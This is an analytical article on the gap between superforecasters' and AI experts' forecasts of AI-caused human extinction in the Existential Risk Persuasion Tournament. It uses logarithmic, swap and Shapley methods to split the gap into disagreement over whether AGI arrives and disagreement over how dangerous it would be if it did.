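# How much of the superforecaster–expert gap on AI extinction risk is about whether advanced AI will arrive?

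## What is the gap, and who disagrees?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances that artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers would devastate humanity or end it. About half were superforecasters, people who had made accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. The rest were experts on one of the dangers or on long-run risks to humanity in general. The experts were usually more worried than the superforecasters, and the gap was especially wide on AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much.

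Before the tournament, there were few estimates of this risk. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, recalled finding a hurried conference survey, some think tank reports, and the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates in *The Precipice*. People also used "AI risk" to mean different things, from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone. So Karger and his colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, spent about six months writing definitions. In the XPT, an AI catastrophe means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction means that AI causes human extinction or reduces the population below 5,000. The team published the full results in the roughly 800-page *Forecasting existential risks*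 (Karger, 2023).

### How the tournament worked

Forecasters first answered alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that each had members of both groups. In the fourth, every team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote out their reasons at each stage, producing more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI gave the winners cash prizes.

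Paying for accuracy was harder. For short-range questions, FRI set aside money to pay forecasters in 2024 and 2030 using a proper scoring rule, which maximizes their expected earnings when they state the probability they actually believe. For longer-range questions, a $10 bonus paid in 2100 would give forecasters little reason to work harder today. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

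FRI addressed the problem with reciprocal scoring. On the long-range questions, participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. FRI scored them on how close those predictions came. The reasoning is that if forecasters expect a skilled group to be close to the truth, their best guess at the group's answer is also their best guess at the truth, so they have a reason to work carefully on the question. This incentive depends on the choice of group, because someone predicting a random passer-by's answer to a difficult question might sensibly write 50% without working on it.

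Karger's team had some evidence that reciprocal scoring works on short-range questions. They split 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them questions that would soon resolve. One group had no reward for accuracy, another earned money for being close to the actual outcome, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. No one knows whether the method also helps with forecasts for 2100.

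In their post on the tournament's AI results, FRI and Rose Hadshar describe the long-range forecasts as incentivised through reciprocal scoring. Karger was more exact in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, explaining that participants were rewarded for their predictions about other people but not for stating their own beliefs, which are the figures FRI mainly reports.

### The forecasts

The medians below come from Hadshar. The number of people who answered stands in brackets.

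| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A good reason to prefer the median, or middle answer, to the average here is that one extreme answer can shift the average a lot. In the first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer alone would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the average, which is roughly 2,500 times the group's final median. But a median doesn't show how widely the group's answers are spread.

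The median expert forecast for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecaster median. The ratio falls to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100. For catastrophe, it falls from 35 to just under 6. But the gap in percentage points grows, reaching 2.6 points for extinction and almost 10 for catastrophe. A disagreement about timing would produce this pattern, since people who expect a danger to come later differ most from the others over the near years. A greater readiness among superforecasters to give very small numbers would also produce it, and the medians alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

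Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on how the forecasts are used. Someone who multiplies the probability of extinction by how much harm it would do will get a result eight times as large with the experts' forecast as with the superforecasters'. For someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5%, the superforecasters think it is already below that level and the experts do not.

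It would be too quick to put the gap down to experts giving high numbers for everything. On extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids, both groups gave about 0.004%. These are also the risks with the best historical record to work from. (Two other figures, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, sometimes stand in for the AI estimates, and Karger himself used them that way later in the same interview. They are the medians for extinction by 2100 from any cause.)

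The participants who were best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates. Hadshar reports that in the top fifth of each group, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among 5 AI experts, which narrows the gap to a factor of less than three. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are better, because five experts are very few and superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting *other superforecasters* well. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small social circle who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may reflect how well they know each other rather than how well they predict the future.

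Estimates of small probabilities can be unreliable. FRI put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. When FRI showed them a list of unlikely events with known odds and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. When FRI took the lowest odds off the list, several people picked the new lowest number. As of September 2024, FRI had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. Their answers may be steadier, but 0.38% is still not a precise measurement.

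### What four months of debate changed

FRI wrote in 2023, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, that it had expected deliberation and argument to make forecasters update on one another, but they mostly did not. Before forecasters saw one another's forecasts, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, it was 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, entirely because the experts' median fell. The superforecasters' median also fell, which widened the gap slightly. As a ratio, the gap went from 12 to about 8.

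Karger puts little weight even on this movement. It passes the usual test of statistical significance only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which they were not after months of discussion. The news also changed during those months. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so a shift in the expert median may partly reflect who stayed. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their minds much anyway, and he sees the dropouts as a bigger problem for measuring persuasion than for the final medians.

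The format may partly explain why so much argument had so little effect. The groups met on an online platform after weeks of earlier work, with no set hours and no moderator to keep them on the point in dispute. Several participants said afterwards that they were tired by then, or that comment threads were a poor place to change anyone's mind. Karger, who read along, thought some exchanges were excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

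In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that neither side materially moved the other, which would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners do. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't live to be embarrassed by the result. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This evidence covers only one side of the dispute, so it doesn't show how far superforecasters were protecting a view of their own.

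### Who the experts were

FRI's full report counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. FRI's posts on the AI results swap these numbers, but the report must be right, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. The "domain experts" in the AI results are the 29 or 30 AI specialists who answered a given question.

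To find experts, FRI wrote to organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised through blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The people they chose ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students and think tank staff. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, meaning that it consists of experts who were available and willing, and doesn't represent a larger population in any defined way.

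The term "superforecaster" has a clearer meaning. Superforecasters earned the title by accurately answering questions over a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or where the price of gold would go. They lack a comparable record on questions about new technology or events many decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the XPT's 172 questions to resolve, and none of those 38 concerned extinction.

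The experts' ties to effective altruism have drawn the most comment. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk. The expert figures cover all 80 experts, so the shares among the AI specialists alone could be higher or lower.

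This might widen the gap, because people who already think AI could kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying the question and to give up four months to argue about it. If so, the experts' 3% partly reflects who chose to take part. One reader of the report also suggested that joining a long forecasting tournament is an odd thing for a working researcher to do, though not for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will end the world. This is conjecture, but the experts' high dropout rate is consistent with it.

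Selection could also have narrowed the gap. Karger suggests that the most alarmed experts may have stayed out because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the topic would bore them. If many others felt the same, the superforecasters who did join were more worried than superforecasters in general, and a fuller sample would show a wider gap. Karger is somewhat reassured that the XPT's expert estimates resemble those in earlier studies, though he grants that surveys with a better-defined sample also suffer from dropouts and low effort. Selection probably affected both medians, but we can't tell from the tournament by how much, or in which direction on balance.

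### Two ways to reach a low number

Even with a perfect sample, forecasts of extinction risk alone wouldn't show what the disagreement is about. Suppose two people each put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.4%. One thinks there is only a 1% chance that anyone builds a dangerously powerful AI this century, but a 40% chance that it kills everyone if they do. The other thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds such an AI, but only a 0.5% chance that it kills everyone if they do. They would give the same answer to the XPT's question while disagreeing widely about both how likely such an AI is and how dangerous it would be.

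The teams' written arguments suggest that both kinds of doubt were at work. In Hadshar's summary, the two central issues were whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any plausible means of causing a catastrophe. But the question of how high the risk would be if advanced AI did arrive appeared only in a questionnaire after the tournament. So we can't tell from the headline medians of 0.38% and 3% how much of the gap is disagreement about whether the technology will come and how much is about whether we would survive it. This matters because, if such an AI arrived, the first of the two imaginary forecasters would have to raise her estimate a hundredfold, while the second would barely change his.

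## How can a gap between two risk estimates be divided?

Each of the two imaginary forecasters reached 0.4% by multiplying two probabilities. This is a shortened version of the law of total probability, a basic rule for combining estimates. To use the full rule, choose a date and divide the future into two cases: either advanced AI arrives by that date or it doesn't. The overall risk is the risk in each case, weighted by how likely the case is:

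unconditional risk = P(arrival) × conditional risk + P(no arrival) × remainder risk

The unconditional risk is the figure XPT forecasters gave during the tournament, without assuming anything about whether advanced AI arrives. P(arrival) is the probability that advanced AI arrives by the chosen date, and P(no arrival) is 100% minus P(arrival). The conditional risk is the chance of extinction if advanced AI has arrived by then, and the remainder risk is the chance of extinction if it hasn't.

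The arrival component of the gap between two people's overall estimates is the part that comes from different values of P(arrival), and the conditional component is the part that comes from different conditional risks.

### Why the remainder risk matters

The remainder risk can be set to zero if the deadline for advanced AI to arrive is also the deadline for the disaster, and if only advanced AI could cause the disaster. AI that hasn't been built by the deadline can't have caused a disaster before it. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) used 2070 as the deadline both for building the AI systems in question and for the catastrophe they might cause, so its remainder risk is zero.

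The XPT's figures don't fit this method. In a postmortem survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Hadshar reports that participants then estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 and by 2200. If AGI arrived in 2080 and killed everyone in 2090, the extinction would count towards the risk by 2100 but fall under "no arrival by 2070". The tournament's own extinction question didn't mention AGI, so it would also count extinction caused by a less capable system.

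A hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it does, a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. She gives it a 30% chance of arriving between 2070 and 2100, with a 2% risk of extinction by 2100 because it would have less time to do harm. In the remaining 30% of futures, AGI doesn't arrive this century, and lesser systems pose a 0.1% risk. Her remainder risk, which applies if AGI doesn't arrive by 2070, is the average of 2% and 0.1%, or 1.05%. Her unconditional risk is 40% × 5% plus 60% × 1.05%, or 2.63%. Leaving out the remainder would give 2%, which omits nearly a quarter of the total risk.

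Leaving out the remainder risk can also mislead a reader who tries to work out how likely someone thinks AGI is. If she had published only her unconditional risk of 2.63% and her conditional risk of 5%, a reader might divide the first by the second and conclude that she thinks AGI is 53% likely by 2070, when her actual figure is 40%. The division does give a ceiling, because the remainder risk can't be negative. Someone who puts the risk at 1% overall and at 4% if AGI arrives can't consistently think that AGI is more than 25% likely.

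People's answers don't always fit the rule above. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post about drawing out experts' reasoning, gives the example of someone who first puts an event at 10%, then estimates the chance of a related development and the chance of the event with and without it. Combined by the rule, the new answers give 13%. The post doesn't force the two figures to agree, and treats the mismatch as a sign that the related development was worth thinking about. That seems reasonable, but dividing the 13% into parts may not show how to divide the original 10%.

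### Three methods, one gap

This example uses two more invented forecasters, with the remainder risk set to zero for both to simplify the arithmetic. Forecaster A thinks advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving and a 2% chance of causing extinction if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Forecaster B puts those chances at 80% and 20%, for a total risk of 16%. B's estimate is 16 times A's, or 15 percentage points higher.

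One method uses the ratio of the two estimates. B's P(arrival) is 1.6 times A's and B's conditional risk is 10 times A's, so B's overall estimate is 1.6 × 10 = 16 times A's. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, ln 1.6 + ln 10 = ln 16, or about 0.47 + 2.30 = 2.77. Dividing each part by the total gives an arrival component of 17% and a conditional component of 83%. This method suits someone who wants to know how much each disagreement contributes to the 16-fold difference.

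Another method is to swap one of A's answers for B's and keep the other. If A adopts B's 80% for arrival but keeps their own 2% conditional risk, A's estimate rises from 1% to 1.6%, which closes 4% of the 15-point gap. If A adopts B's 20% conditional risk but keeps their own 50% for arrival, the estimate rises to 10%, which closes 60%. The other 36%, which statisticians call the interaction, closes only if A changes both answers. It exists because a higher chance of arrival raises the estimate more for someone who thinks arrival is more dangerous. Swapping is the natural method for predicting what would happen if A changed their mind about one thing.

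The drawback is that the result depends on who changes their probability of arrival. If B adopts A's 50%, B's risk estimate falls from 16% to 10%, which closes 40% of the gap, compared with 4% when A adopts B's probability.

The Shapley method avoids choosing between them by averaging. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. It credits each player with the average of what they add across every order in which the players could join. Moving from A to B, changing the arrival estimate adds 0.6 points if done first and 6 points if done second. The average is 3.3 points, or 22% of the gap. Changing the conditional risk adds 9 points if done first and 14.4 points if done second, for an average of 11.7 points, or 78%.

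| Method | Arrival | Conditional | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 17% | 83% | none |
| One swap, starting from A | 4% | 60% | 36% |
| One swap, starting from B | 40% | 96% | −36% |
| Shapley | 22% | 78% | none |

Each Shapley component is the gap that would remain if A and B met halfway on the other factor. If they both put arrival at 65% and kept their own conditional risks, their estimates would be 1.3% and 13%. That 11.7-point gap is the conditional component. If they instead both put conditional risk at 11% and kept their own arrival estimates, they would be 3.3 points apart, which is the arrival component.

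Demographers and economists have long used the same averages. De Boer and Rodrigues (2019), in *Decomposition analysis*, trace them to a method that Bennet published in 1920 for separating changes in prices from changes in quantities. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, applied them to the earnings of Black and White men in the US. Average earnings across all men, including those who earned nothing, equal the share of men who earned anything times the average among those who did, which has the same form as P(arrival) times conditional risk. White men's average was $5,857 higher, and Das Gupta attributed 74.6% of that gap to higher earnings among earners and 25.4% to the larger share of men who earned.

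### What to do with the interaction

*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) argues against sharing out the interaction, which it compares to a cup of instant coffee. The drink takes both powder and water, so crediting all the pleasure of drinking it to whichever went into the cup last would be arbitrary. On this view, the interaction is a joint effect, and an analyst should report it separately.

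Das Gupta took the opposite view. He argued that the interaction appears only because the analyst has chosen one population as the starting point, and that it disappears when the analyst uses the average of the two populations instead. He added that dividing the interaction between the factors doesn't change conclusions about which factor matters more.

For two forecasters, Das Gupta's case for averaging is the stronger one. A comparison over time can naturally start from the earlier date, but neither A nor B comes first. Reporting the interaction separately doesn't solve this, because its sign flips with the starting point. But his reassurance about the conclusions relies on cases where the interaction is small. It was less than 1% of the total change in his example of falling US birth rates, but it is 36% of the gap between A and B. Sharing it out raises the arrival component from 4% to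 22%. The conditional component is still larger, but a reader given only the 22% figure wouldn't guess how little A's estimate would change if A adopted B's view of arrival.

A mathematical argument also supports averaging. The law of total probability is multilinear, which means that if one input changes while the others stay fixed, the result changes in a straight line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that only one attribution method meets five stated conditions for such functions, and for A and B it gives the Shapley result. Two of the conditions are that an input with no effect gets no credit and that an input's name doesn't affect its credit. The logarithmic split fails another condition, which is that moving the zero point of a scale must not change the answer. This objection is weaker for probabilities, which have a real zero, than for temperature, where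 zero is a convention.

All of these methods rank the two components the same way for A and B. When the overall risk is a simple product and B is higher on both inputs, the input with the larger ratio of B's estimate to A's always gets the larger share, and only the size of that share depends on the method. More complicated calculations lack this guarantee. For example, economists often use a related technique, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to split wage gaps between groups across many characteristics at once, and the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion, as *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) points out.

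The guarantee also lapses when the remainder risk comes back in. The Shapley method can still handle it, by splitting the gap into three parts:

- arrival: the difference in P(arrival), times the average amount by which conditional risk exceeds remainder risk
- conditional: the difference in conditional risk, times the average P(arrival)
- remainder: the difference in remainder risk, times the average P(no arrival)

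The first part subtracts the remainder risk because a higher P(arrival) also makes the no-arrival case less likely. If A's remainder risk is 0.1% and B's is 1%, their unconditional risks become 1.05% and 16.2%. Arrival then accounts for 21% of the gap, conditional risk for 77% and the remainder for 2%. The simple logarithmic split no longer applies, because the overall risk is a sum of two products. De Boer and Rodrigues describe an extension that treats each product separately.

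### Ratios and percentage points

Suppose A and B both become certain that advanced AI will arrive, and neither changes their mind about how dangerous it is. A's estimate rises to 2% and B's to 20%. The gap narrows as a ratio, from 16 to 10, but widens in percentage points, from 15 to 18. The ratio falls because A and B no longer disagree about arrival, while the difference in percentage points grows because they no longer discount the danger by the chance that advanced AI never arrives.

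So the number of percentage points that agreement on arrival would remove from the gap depends on which arrival probability the two sides agree on. If they settle on A's 50%, the gap shrinks to 9 points, and if they settle on B's 80%, it shrinks to 14.4. The ratio between their risk estimates would be 10 in either case.

The weakness of ratios is that they depend heavily on very small numbers. If A's conditional risk were 0.002% instead of 2%, the logarithmic arrival component would fall from 17% to 5%. The Shapley arrival component would fall only from 22% to 19%, because 2% and 0.002% are only about two percentage points apart. The logarithmic split can't be calculated when an answer is exactly zero. An analyst can replace the zero with a tiny number, but the choice of number affects the result. This sensitivity is a concern for extinction forecasts because the public's answers moved so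 far in FRI's experiment, and all of that movement would count as meaningful in a logarithmic split.

### Why medians don't multiply

A and B are individuals, but most published figures are medians for whole groups, and these don't obey the law of total probability even when every member of the group does. Take three forecasters, again with no remainder risk:

| | P(arrival) | Conditional risk | Unconditional risk |
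|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Forecaster 2 | 20% | 1% | 0.20% |
| Forecaster 3 | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Median | 20% | 1% | 0.45% |

Multiplying the median P(arrival) by the median conditional risk gives 0.20%, less than half the group's actual median of 0.45%. Forecaster 2 gives the middle estimate for both inputs but has the lowest overall risk estimate of the three.

Medians of the separate answers don't show which arrival probability and conditional risk came from the same forecaster. Pairing the same three values of P(arrival) with the same three conditional risks in different ways can produce a median unconditional risk anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9%, while the product of the medians stays at 0.20%.

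Averages don't solve the problem. The average P(arrival) here is 40% and the average conditional risk is about 3.8%. Their product is 1.5%, but the average unconditional risk is 0.55%. Keiding and Clayton discuss a similar problem in comparisons of disease and death rates, where a ratio of averages can differ from an average of ratios. Geometric means, which average the logarithms, do multiply to give the geometric mean of the unconditional risk, as long as the remainder risk is zero. But a single answer of 0% makes a geometric mean zero, and forecasting studies rarely report geometric means.

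This mismatch appeared when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to assess Carlsmith's argument, whose six premises together lead to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith found that their median probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%. Part of this fivefold difference may come from multiplying medians. Another part may come from individuals' inconsistent answers, for example because they found it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises were true when judging the next. We can't tell from the medians alone how much each contributed.

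With each person's full set of answers, an analyst could calculate every forecaster's remainder risk, find contradictory answers, and check whether the people who doubt that AGI will arrive are also the ones who doubt that it would be dangerous. The analyst could then pair every expert with every superforecaster, split the gap for each pair, and report how widely the results vary. A typical arrival component of 20% could mean that nearly every pair is close to 20%, but it would describe almost no pair if arrival explained most of the gap for some pairs and none of it for others.

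McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in FRI's *Conditional Trees*, where they asked forecasters how various events would change their estimates of AI extinction risk. They scored how informative each event was for each person before averaging the scores, and they warn that the average changes across a group sometimes give a quite different picture. FRI's published summary of the XPT's postmortem survey gives group medians, so any split based on it is an approximation.

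### Accounting and causes

Even with perfect data, a split would only show how much of the difference between two estimates to assign to each input, and wouldn't explain why the inputs differ. Das Gupta warns that the effects his own method assigns to each factor need not be causal, and that there may be hidden forces behind the factors that the method can't identify.

In AI forecasts, a single belief could affect both the probability of arrival and the conditional risk. Some XPT participants argued that AI systems might improve themselves, each version building a better one. Someone who finds this plausible has reason to expect advanced AI sooner and to think it would be hard to control, and so to give higher numbers for both than someone who finds it implausible. If A and B differed only on this point, the Shapley split would still attribute 22% of the gap to arrival and 78% to conditional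 risk, even though a single belief caused all of it. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes the same problem using an invented forecaster whose opinion of institutions' competence affects his answers to several questions that another person treats as separate.

A forecaster who revises one input may also revise the other. Swapping assumes that A could accept B's 80% for arrival and still put the conditional risk at 2%. But if A was persuaded by evidence that AI is advancing much faster than expected, A might also conclude that safety research has less time to catch up, and raise the conditional risk as well. A's overall estimate would then rise by more than the 0.6 points calculated from the swap. If the evidence instead showed that AI becomes capable gradually, with plenty of chances to correct mistakes, A might raise P(arrival) but lower the conditional risk, leaving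 the overall estimate no higher than before.

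## What do the tournament's own follow-up answers show?

In the postmortem survey, which participants filled in between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI asked how likely AGI was to arrive by 2070 and how likely extinction would be if it did. These answers and the tournament's extinction forecasts are enough to try to divide the gap into disagreement about whether AGI will arrive and disagreement about how likely extinction would be if it did.

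### How FRI ran the survey

Of the 89 superforecasters, 78 answered the AGI questions, as did 23 of the 32 AI experts. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar notes that FRI gave no incentives for the survey answers and that participants did not work together on them. Participants answered the survey once and did not have to defend a conditional risk of 1% or 6% to a teammate.

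Besides AGI, the survey covered engineered and natural pathogens, which FRI had kept out of the main tournament because some of its funders feared spreading dangerous information. Participants also said how they would divide money and researchers among risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers, so the superforecasters wanted more work on AI risk despite their low estimates of it.

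OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, while the survey was open. The tournament forecasts closed on October 31, so they all predate ChatGPT, but the survey medians may mix answers from before and after its release. If a participant became more confident that AGI would arrive after trying ChatGPT, and then answered the survey in December, their AGI estimate might not fit the extinction estimate they gave in October, even if their views were consistent at each time.

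### Comparing the same people

The tournament's headline medians for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, include people who skipped the survey. Hadshar therefore recalculated them for the people who answered it:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

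Among the superforecasters who answered both questions, assuming AGI raised the median estimate by a factor of 4.4. Comparing the headline 0.38% with the survey's 1% would give a misleading factor of 2.6, entirely because the two medians come from different samples.

The headline median covers 88 superforecasters, ten more than the survey. Even if all ten missing superforecasters had given forecasts above the middle, leaving them out would move the median only five places down the ranking. That was enough to lower it from 0.38% to 0.225%, so a slightly different group of superforecasters could easily have produced a noticeably different figure.

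The match is less exact for the AI experts. The 2% median comes from 21 people and the other two medians from 23, presumably because two survey respondents had not made the tournament forecast.

### Splitting the gap

The simplest approach is to ignore the remainder risk at first and treat each group as a single forecaster whose answers are the group's medians. Multiplying the chance of AGI by the conditional risk gives 13% × 1% = 0.13% for the superforecasters and 20% × 6% = 1.2% for the AI experts. The second figure is 9.2 times the first, close to the actual ratio of 8.9. Multiplying medians need not give such a close match, so the agreement is a reason to think the split is at least roughly right, though errors that cancel out could also have produced it.

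In natural logarithms, the total gap of 2.22 is the sum of 0.43 from the arrival ratio of 1.5 and 1.79 from the conditional ratio of 6. The arrival component therefore accounts for about 19% of the gap and the conditional component for about 81%.

If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 20% for AGI but kept their own estimate of the risk if it arrives, the product of their two answers would rise from 0.13% to 0.20%, closing about 7% of the gap with the experts' product. If they instead kept their own 13% for AGI but adopted the experts' conditional risk of 6%, their product would rise to 0.78%, closing about 61% of the gap. The remaining third of the gap would close only if they changed both answers.

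| Method | Arrival | Conditional | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 19% | 81% | none |
| One swap, starting from superforecasters | 7% | 61% | 33% |
| One swap, starting from AI experts | 39% | 93% | −33% |
| Shapley | 23% | 77% | none |

(Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The disagreement about whether AGI will arrive explains more of the gap when the experts adopt the superforecasters' forecast than when the superforecasters adopt theirs. If the experts adopted the superforecasters' 13% probability of AGI, their estimate of extinction risk would fall from 1.2% to 0.78%, closing 39% of the gap. If they instead adopted the superforecasters' view of the danger, they would close more than twice as much.

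Arrival would explain half of the gap on a logarithmic scale only if the groups differed about arrival by the same factor as they do about conditional risk. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, so the experts would have had to put it at 78%. The experts' median was 20%, so most of them were also fairly doubtful that AGI, as the survey defined it, would come by then.

### The risk if AGI does not arrive by 2070

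The two products are well below the risk estimates that participants gave in the tournament, at 0.13% against 0.225% for the superforecasters and 1.2% against 2% for the experts. If we take the medians at face value, the remaining 0.095 and 0.8 percentage points must come from futures in which AGI has not arrived by 2070. The superforecasters think such futures are 87% likely, and the experts 80%. Dividing the remaining risk by these probabilities gives an AI extinction risk in those futures of about 0.11% for the superforecasters and 1% for the experts.

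About two-fifths of each group's total risk estimate comes from futures without AGI by 2070. For experts, that part alone is as high as the risk superforecasters estimate when they assume AGI arrives by then.

This remainder could reflect late AGI and less capable systems, but part of it could also come from combining medians, or forecasts made on different dates. It is the least reliable figure in the calculation because it is the difference between two small numbers. If the superforecasters' conditional risk were 1.5% instead of 1%, their remainder risk would fall from 0.11% to about 0.03%. If it were 0.5%, the remainder risk would rise to 0.18%.

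When the Shapley method includes the remainder, arrival by 2070 accounts for 12% of the full gap of 1.775 percentage points, conditional risk for 46% and the remainder for 42%. Arrival's share is smaller than before because the experts also see danger in futures without AGI by 2070.

The 12% may not be everything that arrival contributes, since the groups may also disagree about whether AGI will arrive between 2070 and 2100. If that disagreement explained the whole remainder, arrival would account for 54% of the gap. But this would require the groups to agree completely about the dangers of AGI that arrives after 2070, even though they disagreed sixfold about the dangers of AGI that arrives before then.

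A more natural guess is that the two groups disagree about the later period in much the same way as they do about the earlier one. The experts' remainder risk is about nine times the superforecasters', which is roughly what we would expect if the experts thought late AGI was 1.5 times as likely and six times as dangerous. If we divide the remainder in the same proportions as the logarithmic split, disagreement about arrival accounts for about 20% of the total gap. We can't confirm this from the survey, which had no question about arrival between 2070 and 2100.

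### A fourfold increase and a sixfold gap

In FRI's summary of these answers, Hadshar instead emphasises that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of extinction risk when they assume AGI arrives by 2070. This could suggest that their estimates are low mainly because they doubt AGI will arrive, and that the gap with experts would largely disappear if they were sure it was coming.

Doubt about AGI does lower the superforecasters' estimate, which rises from 0.225% to 1% when they assume AGI. But the AI experts have doubts too, and assuming AGI triples their estimate, from 2% to 6%. The gap narrows only to the extent that the superforecasters' estimate grows by a larger factor, and 4.4 is not much larger than 3. To match the experts' 6%, the superforecasters would have had to raise their estimate nearly 27-fold.

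Assuming that AGI arrives therefore reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates only from 8.9 to 6, and it widens the gap from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. Even with that assumption, the median superforecaster gives a risk half as high as the experts gave without it.

These figures also provide a check on the earlier split, because they don't rely on estimates of when AGI will arrive. On a log scale, the fall from 8.9 to 6 closes 18% of the gap, almost the same as the 19% from comparing the groups' arrival estimates directly. The two calculations use the same conditional medians, though, so an error in those would affect both.

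### How precise is the split?

The 23 AI experts are a small sample, and they were not drawn at random from a larger group. Even if they had been, a standard 95% confidence interval for their median would run from the seventh-lowest answer to the seventh-highest. For the 78 superforecasters, it would run from about the 30th-lowest answer to the 49th. These intervals are narrow if the answers near the middle are close together, but the shift from 0.38% to 0.225% suggests that the superforecasters' middle answers on extinction were spread out.

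Rounding adds to the uncertainty. People tend to give round numbers, so someone who answers 1% may mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. That difference would hardly matter for a probability near 50%, but here it could move the conditional ratio from 6 to anywhere between 4 and 12.

Participants' views on AGI also seem not to have been very settled. Hadshar reports that about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts of all kinds, the shares were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can't plausibly explain such large differences. Some people may have used "agree" to mean that AGI was a serious possibility, in which case their probability estimates are the better guide. But they may also have had no firm probability in mind.

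The AI experts' arrival estimate is uncertain for another reason. When FRI included experts on other risks, the median chance of AGI by 2070 among all 59 experts was 25%, five points higher than among the AI experts alone. Specialists in nuclear war or pandemics probably don't have better reasons to expect AGI than people who work on AI, so chance may account for some of the difference.

The table below shows how the logarithmic split responds to modest changes in these answers.

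| Change to the medians | Arrival | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 81% |
| Superforecasters' conditional risk is 0.5% | 15% | 85% |
| Superforecasters' conditional risk is 1.5% | 24% | 76% |
| AI experts' chance of AGI is 15% | 7% | 93% |
| AI experts' chance of AGI is 25% | 27% | 73% |
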